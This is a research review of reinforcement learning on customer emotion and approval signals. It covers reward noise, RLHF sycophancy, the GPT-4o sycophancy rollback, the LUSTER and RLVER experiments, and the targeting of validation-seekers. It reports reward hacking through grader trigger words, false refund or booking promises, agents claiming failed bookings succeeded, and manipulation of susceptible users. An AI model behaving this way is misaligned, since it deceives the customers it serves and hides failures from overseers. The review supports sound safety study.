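A reply that pleases 60% of customers scores 0.50, and one that pleases 50% scores 0.45. The detector halves the gap between them but keeps them in the right order, so training still favours the better reply, though it needs more conversations to do so.

The 0.5 in the formula is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with random errors and concluded that this difference decides the direction of learning. When it is positive, the policy eventually favours good replies. When it is zero, the policy drifts in no consistent direction, and when it is negative, the policy comes to favour bad replies. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted.

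In practice, wrong rewards sometimes do almost as little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and inverted the test results for randomly chosen problems. Inverting 20% of them lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. Errors in individual replies to a problem did more damage than errors in all the replies together, because they distorted the comparison between replies. Other models can be more sensitive to errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, while a Qwen model lost only about four points with 40% flipped.

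All of this assumes that the errors have nothing to do with how the agent replies. Now suppose that placating raises the detector's false alarms from 20% to 50%. That is easy to imagine in a text chat, where a warm apology prompts the customer to write "thanks, that's kind of you" while still having no parcel. A placating reply that pleases half the customers then scores:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60

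The placating reply beats the honest reply, which pleases 60% of customers and scores 0.50. Even if the placating reply pleased nobody, it would still score 0.50 and tie with the honest one.

An audit before training would probably miss this. If only 5% of the agent's replies are placating, and displeased customers are equally common after both kinds of reply, the detector's overall false-alarm rate is 21.5%, barely above 20%. Once training has made 90% of replies placating, the rate is 47%. The audit's result would be accurate only for the mix of replies the agent gave before training.

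In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such grading errors deliberately. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a grader that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct grader, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but soon every answer earned full reward, which left little to learn from. With "python", it wrote something resembling program code and made up the output.

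A service agent could go wrong in both ways. An agent can be warm and still solve the problem, so a detector that overrates warmth would mostly waste the training signal. A false promise, however, replaces the solution. False promises are rare at the start, and Egashira and colleagues found that rare tricks tended to die out when they conflicted with correct answers. But in their experiment a correct sum earned as much reward as the trick, while a correct refusal earns less than a false promise, so false promises may not die out in the same way.

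Switching back to the correct grader for one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse required switching back every second step.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly criticizes the optimistic results, noting that studies of random noise leave out the errors in a real test suite, which recur on the same tasks every time. Plesner and colleagues saw something close to this when they replaced their program tests with a language model's judgment. With a small judge, the true score rose from 0.487 to 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The true score reached 0.871 with a larger judge, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. These were single runs, so they show that the pattern can happen but give little evidence of how often.

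Real errors are not always harmful. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which faulty program tests inflated the training reward by more than eight points but barely changed performance on new problems. They conclude that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. An emotion detector's errors depend heavily on what customers write, which in turn depends on the agent.

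### When agreement earns more than correction

Sycophancy is the best-studied case of a reward favouring the pleasant reply over the right one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when sycophancy is made worse by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between replies. For prompts where the user believes something false, they divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user.

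The drift formula implies that sycophancy rises exactly when, among the replies the starting policy already gives, the agreeing ones have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than the correcting ones. With gentle training, the model will agree more if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger training, a few replies with extreme rewards can dominate the average of exp(reward / β) and even reverse the direction of the change.

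To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest, which were the majority. The agreeing replies may have scored well partly because of their encouraging style, which the researchers did not control for.

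The bias has to come from the people who supply the preferences, possibly because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They have not tested this, but an emotion reward would be an extreme case, because the reward is the reaction of the same customer who believes a refund is due, and no independent person looks at the reply.

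Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies on prompts with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is:

penalty = β × log(average exp(reward / β) for agreeing replies ÷ the same average for correcting replies)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with two replies, if we treat the placating reply as the agreeing one, the penalty is 0.3. Both replies then earn 0.6, so the split stays at 70% to 30% for any β. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve most of the reward's other benefits.

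The proof is sound, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when selecting among replies. The remedy also needs software that detects agreement with a false belief, and a policy can learn to exploit that software's errors too. For a service agent, the penalty would apply to the false promise in reply (b), which endorses the customer's mistaken belief about the refund, but not to the warm apology in reply (c), which endorses nothing false.

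### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of a deployed model shaped by users' approval comes from ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week in April 2025. OpenAI rolled out an update to its underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

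The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

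The checks before release mostly looked good, but OpenAI's automatic tests did not measure sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

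OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, and it describes several changes made at once, so it does not show how the model would have behaved if the clicks had been the only change. But it shows that a reward for approval can cause trouble even as a small part of the overall reward, when the signals that were restraining it lose influence.

### Clicks and moods

Most of the differences between an emotion score and an approval click make the emotion score riskier to train on. Customers decide whether to click, so one who suspects that a friendly answer is wrong can withhold the thumbs-up, and one who dislikes a refusal can still give the agent credit for honesty. An emotion detector records the pleasure or disappointment either way. It also makes errors that the agent can learn to exploit, whereas recording a click requires no interpretation.

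Customers rarely click to give feedback, but an emotion score rates every turn, so training on it pushes the agent to please the customer throughout the conversation. Both signals are recorded before the outcome is known, so a false promise can score well on both.

The emotion score has one advantage over thumbs-up ratings. A user told that their anger is entirely justified may click thumbs-up while still furious, but a detector would give that conversation a low score. An agent trained on emotion would probably learn to calm customers down, whereas the GPT-4o update sometimes made users more agitated.

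## What did agents trained on emotion do?

Few researchers have trained an agent on emotion scores and then checked whether it still did its job. The closest test for customer service used LUSTER, the booking agent whose reward compares several replies to the same message. Feng and colleagues trained it with the emotion reward alone, with a task-success reward alone and with both, so comparing the versions shows what the emotion score contributed.

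### Happier customers, fewer bookings

LUSTER's customers want things such as a train, a hotel or a restaurant. One customer wants a Saturday train from Cambridge to Stansted Airport after 14:15 and asks how long the journey takes. The agent first learned to imitate human operators from 8,438 recorded conversations, then trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated customer. Each finished version was evaluated in 3,000 conversations with the simulated customer.

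Feng and colleagues made these conversations harder than usual. In many earlier experiments, the simulated customer received the agent's intended action directly, so a clumsy reply worked as well as a clear one. LUSTER's customer receives only the words, which a separate program interprets. That program makes mistakes too, which helps explain why success rates are low for every system in the study.

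A conversation counts as a success if the agent gives all the information requested, finds something that meets the customer's requirements, and makes a booking where one is needed. Sentiment is the customer's average emotion score over the conversation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The content error rate covers details the agent meant to include but left out, and details it made up.

The researchers ran the comparison on two small language models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-mini (about 4 billion). They chose Phi because it had done worst after imitation training.

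| Training | Llama: success | Sentiment | Errors | Phi: success | Sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
| Labels and success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
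| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

Of the Llama agents, the one trained only on the emotion reward had the happiest customers but completed the fewest tasks. Its task success rate fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, and content errors rose by almost half. Feng and colleagues report significance tests only for improvements, not for this drop. But with 3,000 conversations in each group, the 5.7-point drop is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to which conversations were sampled. A second training run could still give a different result.

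Feng and colleagues suggest that the agent can please the simulated customer even when its reply contains invented or incomplete information. That seems plausible, since a customer who is told about a train at just the right time has no timetable to check it against. Inventing a train is similar to the false refund promise, but less serious.

With Phi, the emotion reward alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%. This is weaker evidence than the fall with Llama, because the gain is only about 1.8 standard errors. Feng and colleagues tested this version against the one trained without emotion labels, and that difference is significant. They suspect that training on sentiment alone is unstable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways.

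Another possible explanation is that training changed Phi less. Its sentiment rose by 0.035, compared with 0.062 for Llama, and it started as the weaker agent. Its training may have ended before over-optimisation began. Two models are too few to tell these explanations apart, but the emotion reward raised the content error rate in both.

Training on both rewards gave the highest success rate with each model, but most of the improvement came from the success reward. Adding the emotion reward to the success reward raised success by 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi, and both gains are smaller than their standard error of about 1.3 points. With Phi, customers were slightly less happy under both rewards than under the success reward alone. There is stronger evidence that the success reward prevented the damage seen with Llama, where the agent completed 58.0% of tasks with both rewards and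 49.0% with the emotion reward alone.

Customer mood and task success were only loosely connected when LUSTER was compared with older systems. In the same harder test, EmoLoop completed 37.2% of its tasks with an average customer sentiment of 0.380, while LUSTER completed 58.0% with a sentiment of 0.352. A company that chose between the two based on customer mood would pick EmoLoop, which completed fewer tasks.

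### LUSTER with real people

Feng and colleagues also paid online participants to carry out made-up booking tasks with three agents. Afterwards, participants said whether the agent had found what they were looking for, given them all the information, and supplied a reference number for any booking. They also rated their own sentiment from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Valid ratings | Perceived success | Sentiment (1–5) |
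|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 0.826 | 3.86 |
| LUSTER, imitation only | 98 | 0.878 | 4.05 |
| LUSTER, both rewards | 99 | 0.909 | 4.22 |

The figures rise in the hoped-for order, but the differences are small. The paper marks both versions of LUSTER as significantly better than EmoLoop on perceived success, but only the full version on sentiment. It reports no test between the two versions, whose perceived success rates differ by less than one standard error (90 of 99 people against 86 of 98). The imitation-only version's lead over EmoLoop in perceived success is only about one standard error in a plain comparison of proportions, so the paper presumably used a different kind of test.

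If the full version is better, the emotion reward may not be the reason. The imitation-only version also lacks the emotion labels and the success reward, so the human test can't separate the effects of the three. The agent trained on emotion alone completed the fewest bookings, but nobody tested it with people, so we don't know whether it would have pleased real customers.

The full version asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of its logged conversations, up from 53.1% with imitation only, and said a warm goodbye in 22.2%, up from 10.2%. Apologies accompanied by an attempt to fix the problem rose only from 18.9% to 22.0%. This is mildly reassuring, because an agent that had learned to placate customers would probably apologise much more.

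Clarifying questions were often useful because the participants wrote tersely. One opened with "Train day sunday." EmoLoop replied that ten trains left London King's Cross at 05:00, although the customer had mentioned neither the station nor the time. But LUSTER also asked questions when nothing needed clarifying. After one customer had received everything and written "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked for the day of travel, the departure point and the destination.

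In another conversation, a customer wanted a train, but LUSTER asked about a postcode and phone number left over from an earlier task. When the customer objected, LUSTER responded well by apologising, naming a specific train and offering to book it, though a better agent would not have made the mistake.

Two language models also compared 500 pairs of simulated conversations, and both preferred the full version to the one trained only by imitation. This adds little evidence about the bookings, because the judges were told to consider the agent's emotional performance as well as its success. In one published example, both agents gave the correct journey time and got the same sentiment scores, but the judge preferred LUSTER because it had mentioned how many trains were available.

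### From advice to comfort

RLVER, which trains a model to comfort people with personal troubles, produced a much larger change. Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model that scored 13.3 out of 100 on a benchmark. Their best trained version scored 79.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the benchmark's leading model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated person close to despair (an emotion score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%.

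The benchmark is almost the same as the reward, since both use the simulated person's final emotion score. The same language model played the people in training and in the test, with the same eight kinds of hidden intention, although the test scenarios were new. The jump in score therefore shows that the agent learned to raise this simulator's emotion score, but it is weak evidence of how real people would feel.

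The agent shifted from offering solutions to offering empathy. Wang and colleagues placed each model on a scale from −5 (replies devoted to solutions) to +5 (replies devoted to empathy). The original model scored far toward the solution end, and the best trained version scored +4.08. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. The instructions also encouraged this shift, because they gave the model the goal of improving a friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer.

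Wang and colleagues describe advice and analysis as "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward kept the agent from exploiting. Sometimes they are; a person whose friendship has just ended, for example, may not want a list of five steps. But in 184 of the 500 training scenarios (37%), the simulated person wanted advice, a critical analysis of the problem or an explanation of other people's behaviour. A refund agent's job is also to analyse the problem and propose a remedy.

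The simulated people responded better to the advice that remained. Early in training, a reply containing advice lowered their emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, advice from the best version of the agent raised it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned when and how to offer advice. A service agent could likewise learn when and how to refuse a request, and explain the repair only once the customer is ready to listen.

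A language model also scored the trained agents on five skills, including "solution crafting", the ability to offer practical and personal suggestions. Every version trained with the ordinary simulated people scored higher on this skill than the original model, which seems to contradict the move away from solutions. The scoring guide partly explains this, because it awards 4 points out of 5 for support suited to the person's mood, such as an invitation to make a cup of hot tea. To earn all 5, a model must also be able to drop the advice and keep the person company when they don't need advice. The guide rewards suggestions that people can act on, but nobody checked whether acting on them would solve the problem.

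The agent that made the best suggestions did not please people the most. Wang and colleagues trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply and others to reply directly. With PPO, the version that replied directly earned the top mark for solution crafting, 3.77, but scored 61.7 on the benchmark. The version that reasoned first was stronger on empathy and insight and scored 79.2.

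#### What stricter simulated people changed

Simulated people who are easy to please could teach an agent to placate people. Wang and colleagues concede that their ordinary simulated person may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses what the person wanted. Their stricter version gives credit only when the agent addresses the person's hidden intention, and it reveals less about that intention. The table shows benchmark scores for agents trained and tested with each version.

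| Simulated people in training | Agent reasons first? | Ordinary test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Stricter | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best agent's score fell by about a quarter when it met stricter people, so some of its success may have depended on how willing the people it trained with were to accept encouragement. But it still outscored the agents that had trained with the stricter people when they were tested there too. It should have done much worse if it had only learned to offer empty encouragement.

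Wang and colleagues think the stricter simulated people gave too little positive feedback for a weak model to learn from. The agent that reasoned first also became worse at solution crafting when trained with stricter people, probably because most of its conversations went badly before it suggested anything. A developer who makes simulated customers harder to please to discourage placating may therefore get an agent that is less pleasant and no more helpful.

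All of this work is on emotional support, where people often come to feel better, so the shift towards empathy may well be right. If a service agent were trained the same way, we would need separate evidence that it still solved customers' problems, for example by arranging a repair.

*EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that makes a simulated person less upset or more willing to engage. This makes it easier to tell which replies helped, but it also rewards soothing turns in conversations that later fail.

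### What real users' reactions taught a chatbot

Unlike LUSTER and RLVER, which learned from simulated reactions, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used real ones in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained small models on 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, to predict how a person would react to a given reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and one of these models chose among them.

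The study did not use reinforcement learning or change BlenderBot itself. Choosing the best of 20 replies is a mild form of optimisation, because the chatbot might have written any of them anyway. The predictors were also crude. The joy predictor was right 67.5% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%.

Even so, the choice of signal changed the chatbot's behaviour. The table shows what percentage of 200 replies had each property. A language model judged the replies, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

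| Replies chosen to produce | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular reaction | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 3.0% |
| Any answer at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| A positive answer of five words or more | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| A joyful answer of five words or more | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 8.0% |

Choosing replies that would keep people talking made the chatbot more provocative, while choosing ones that would please them halved the controversial replies and made unfriendly ones rarer. Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen for joy in 36.5% of comparisons and the ordinary replies in 27.0%, with the rest tied. A mood score can therefore be a clear improvement on an engagement score, and a service agent trained on mood should have little incentive to provoke customers.

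The joy signal also brought some less welcome changes. Insincere replies rose from 20% to 22.5%, a difference of five replies that could easily be due to chance. Off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%, perhaps because cheerful but irrelevant questions easily get cheerful answers. Pang and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects. In customer service, the serious subject is often having to refuse a customer's request.

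### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

An agent trained on customers' moods is likely to become warmer, so it matters whether warmth itself has drawbacks. Two groups of researchers gave conflicting answers in 2026. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned models to imitate example replies rather than training them with an emotion reward. Their evidence is therefore about the effects of warmth, however an agent acquires it.

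In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a language model to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

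The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, a large increase given that the original models' rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement from the warm model but a correction from the original. Anger did not widen the gap significantly. This matters for customer service because upset customers are probably more often angry than sad.

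Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' errors. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length left 6.99 points of the 7.43-point increase in errors. Their scores on mathematics and broad knowledge barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

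#### The case for a different culprit

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) call the earlier team's conclusion incomplete in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They say researchers also need a model fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of tone, to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the training data. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the kind of request.

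The models trained on the original replies also got worse, often at least as much as those trained on the warm ones. On school mathematics, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and to 0.59 with the warm ones. On a test of honesty under pressure, Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.34 with the original replies and to 0.42 with the warm ones. Across the three models and the four sets of questions that both papers used, the warm version did better than the tone-neutral version seven times, worse four times and the same once.

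Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between training and testing. The training conversations are long, casual chats, while most of the tests ask a single precise question, and training a model on one can make it worse at the other. When the researchers instead used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared.

Both results can be right. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, while the earlier study tested cold fine-tuning only on larger ones. Fine-tuning on casual chats may harm small models so much that the effect of tone is hard to see. It seems to do less harm to larger models, so any harm from warmth is easier to see.

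Shi and colleagues' own results also contain signs that warmth matters. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without fine-tuning it, its score on factual questions fell from 0.732 to 0.620. A mismatch in training data can't explain that drop, though the test required an exact match and may have penalised chattier wording. But the same instruction raised the model's honesty under pressure from 0.120 to 0.440.

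The better-matched training data shows a drawback of warmth more clearly. Training on uniformly warm replies lowered honesty under pressure in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama. When the examples were instead firm with users who were wrong and warm with users who wanted support, honesty was higher than with uniform warmth in all three models, at 0.42 for Llama. Warmth may be a problem mainly when the model should disagree.

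Emotional messages from users improved some results and worsened others. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to ordinary test questions and found that honesty improved in all six models, while medical reasoning got worse in five. The ordinary Llama model sometimes responded to a distressed person's medical question by pointing to crisis services without answering it. A service agent could similarly respond to a customer's distress without dealing with their lost parcel.

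#### A reward for sounding empathetic

Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, which comes closest to the training at issue here. Most of the reward came from a language model's judgment of how empathetic each reply was, with smaller terms for length and general quality. The reward did not measure how customers reacted.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy of counselling replies (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
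| Factual recall | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| School mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Medical knowledge | 0.61 | 0.63 |

After training on detected emotion, the model's empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty declined. The decline in recall, measured on 500 questions, is about twice its standard error. The decline in honesty was measured on 125 questions and could be due to chance. These results come from one training run on one model, and Shi and colleagues call them preliminary.

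Shi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that Wang and colleagues trained for RLVER. Wang and colleagues checked whether emotion training had damaged the model by testing mathematics, programming and instruction following, and found only small changes. Shi and colleagues' model also kept its mathematical ability, but it got worse at factual recall and honesty, which the RLVER experiments did not test. A developer who checks an emotion-trained agent only on mathematics and code could miss the damage that matters most to a customer asking about a refund.

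### How much placating did these experiments find?

The clearest sign of placating comes from the Llama version of LUSTER trained on emotion alone, which made customers happier but solved fewer of their problems. This is not proof, because Feng and colleagues report average sentiment across all conversations, which could rise if the successful conversations became more pleasant. If the agent had learned to placate, customers whose bookings failed should have become happier too. Anyone repeating the experiment could check this by reporting sentiment separately for failed bookings.

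The other experiments show why placating is a risk, but they don't show that it is inevitable. RLVER's agent gave more comfort and little advice because comfort raised the score. Pang and colleagues' chatbot became friendlier, and crowdworkers thought its replies were better. Phi completed slightly more bookings when trained on emotion alone. An emotion reward seems to push an agent towards pleasant replies in every case, and whether this hurts the customer depends on how often the pleasant reply is also the useful one.

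The emotion reward was useful fairly often in these experiments, partly because the agents rarely had good reason to disappoint anyone. LUSTER has no company rules to enforce and no refunds to refuse, so its training could not reward it for wrongly promising one. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation, since it trains on simulated satisfaction ratings under a limit on costs. But none of these agents faced the customer who asks for a refund on day 45, when the most pleasing reply is false.

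## Which customers gain and which lose?

The results for LUSTER and RLVER are averages over everyone the agents talked to. Each agent uses one policy for all of those people, who want different things. After a late delivery, one customer may want a new date and another may want to hear that they were right to be annoyed. Few say which they want at the start, so the agent has to reply without knowing.

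Suppose a quarter of customers mainly want the agent to agree with them, while the rest want it to tell them if they have made a mistake. These invented emotion scores show how customers react when they are in fact mistaken:

| | Agent agrees | Agent corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who want agreement (25%) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Other customers (75%) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.625 |

Three in four customers prefer to be corrected, but agreement gets a higher average reward because the other quarter react more strongly. Training will therefore push an agent that cannot distinguish the two groups to agree with everyone. An agent that can distinguish them gets a higher average reward, 0.75, by agreeing with the quarter who prefer agreement and correcting the rest.

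*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) calls the first outcome a threshold shift and the second targeting. Under targeting, only customers who want agreement get bad advice, while under a threshold shift, customers who want the truth get bad advice too. Earlier theory predicted that training would average over groups it can't distinguish, but not how the resulting agent would behave.

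### What a share of validation-seekers did to everyone else

Zhang and colleagues used RLVER's kind of training on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but varied the mix of simulated people. In the set that Wang and colleagues used, 24.6% of the people are validation-seekers, who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on sets with 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, in ten runs. The agents did not receive the person's goal, and the reward was the person's final emotion score.

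The researchers then tested the agents on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had found half of these posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and mentioned no fault of theirs. Two language models classified the replies, and each matched the human annotators at least 96% of the time on 132 replies where both annotators agreed.

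The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate, but each 10-point increase in their share raised it by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection. Some test messages ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the six runs with a quarter or half validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made such a request and by 13 points when they didn't. The request blocked an estimated 13% of the rise, with an uncertainty range from zero to about a third. Even in the original model, it lowered endorsement by less than four points.

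Individual runs varied a good deal. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 13.4 points in one run with 25% validation-seekers and by 10.6 points in one with 50%. The trend across all ten runs is clear, but a developer could not use the share of validation-seekers to predict exactly how much a particular agent will change.

### A lower bar, with the same ability to tell people apart

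Two changes could lead an agent to endorse more people who are at fault. It might respond less to whether a person is at fault, or it might still respond to that but need less reason to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities.

Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the agent endorses, and F the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0. Then:

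discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination measures how differently the agent treats the two groups. The criterion, c, is the bar for endorsement, and a lower c means the agent endorses more readily. The table applies the formulas to the original model, to an agent trained with customers half of whom were validation-seekers (calculated from the trends that one judge found), and to a hypothetical agent that no longer discriminates between the groups.

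| Agent | Endorses people not at fault | Endorses people at fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Half validation-seekers | 79% | about 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| No discrimination (invented) | 61% | 61% | 0 | −0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered the criterion, c, by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, while d′ rose slightly or stayed about the same. The calculation assumes that both groups follow normal curves with equal spread, which can't be checked from a single pair of rates.

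Some people gained, because the original model did not endorse 39% of the people whom readers found blameless, and the trained agents endorsed more of them. But the trained agents also endorsed more people who were in the wrong, including those who had asked to be told if they were.

### Does the emotion score have to be the reward?

Agents trained with more validation-seekers also drifted further from the original model, so the drift might have caused the endorsements. When Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had drifted the same distance, the mix still had an effect. No agent trained without validation-seekers moved by more than three points at any distance.

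They then removed the emotion score from the reward. Instead, another language model rated each whole conversation from 1 to 10, without being given the person's goal, the emotion score or any instructions about agreement. Under this reward, increasing the share of validation-seekers from none to half raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion reward. The ratings still correlated with the emotion score at 0.76, presumably because the conversations included the simulated person's reactions. A service company that replaces its emotion detector with a general quality rating of transcripts could have the same problem.

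Two features of the training conversations may explain why the agreement spread. People's opening messages were weak clues to what they wanted, and a guess based on them would be right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Training also compares several attempts at a reply, and the agents rarely produced a challenging one among them, so people who would have welcomed a challenge seldom had the chance to reward it. Over training, the agents' endorsement of simulated people who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

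### When the agent knows whom to please

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents that were told the person's goal, either in their instructions or in the person's first message. These agents learned to target their endorsements by goal. They endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did. There was still a small spillover, with at-fault posters who asked for honesty endorsed about 3.5 points more often than by the original model. Stating the goal changed who was endorsed but did not tie endorsements more closely to who was right.

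In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated user ratings. In mock therapy conversations, some users gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as gambling. The model received a short profile of each user, which described these susceptible users as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

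The model learned to target susceptible users even faster when the cue was arbitrary and they differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Zhang and colleagues found no targeting with an arbitrary tag, but they ran that test only once and the training settled into an unusual pattern, so it is still unclear whether an arbitrary cue is generally enough.

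A conversation can also reveal who is susceptible. Williams and colleagues made half the users susceptible and gave all users identical opening messages. After training, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. The model therefore harmed some of the other users because it mistook them for susceptible ones. This result lies between targeting and a threshold shift, and real service conversations probably do too, since an agent picks up clues about a customer as it goes along. Zhang and colleagues tested only single replies, so they could have missed an agent that becomes more selective later in a conversation.

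#### A booking that never happened

In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, every customer was susceptible. When the agent tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, the booking tool returned an error that the customer could not see. Customers tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error. Through training, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

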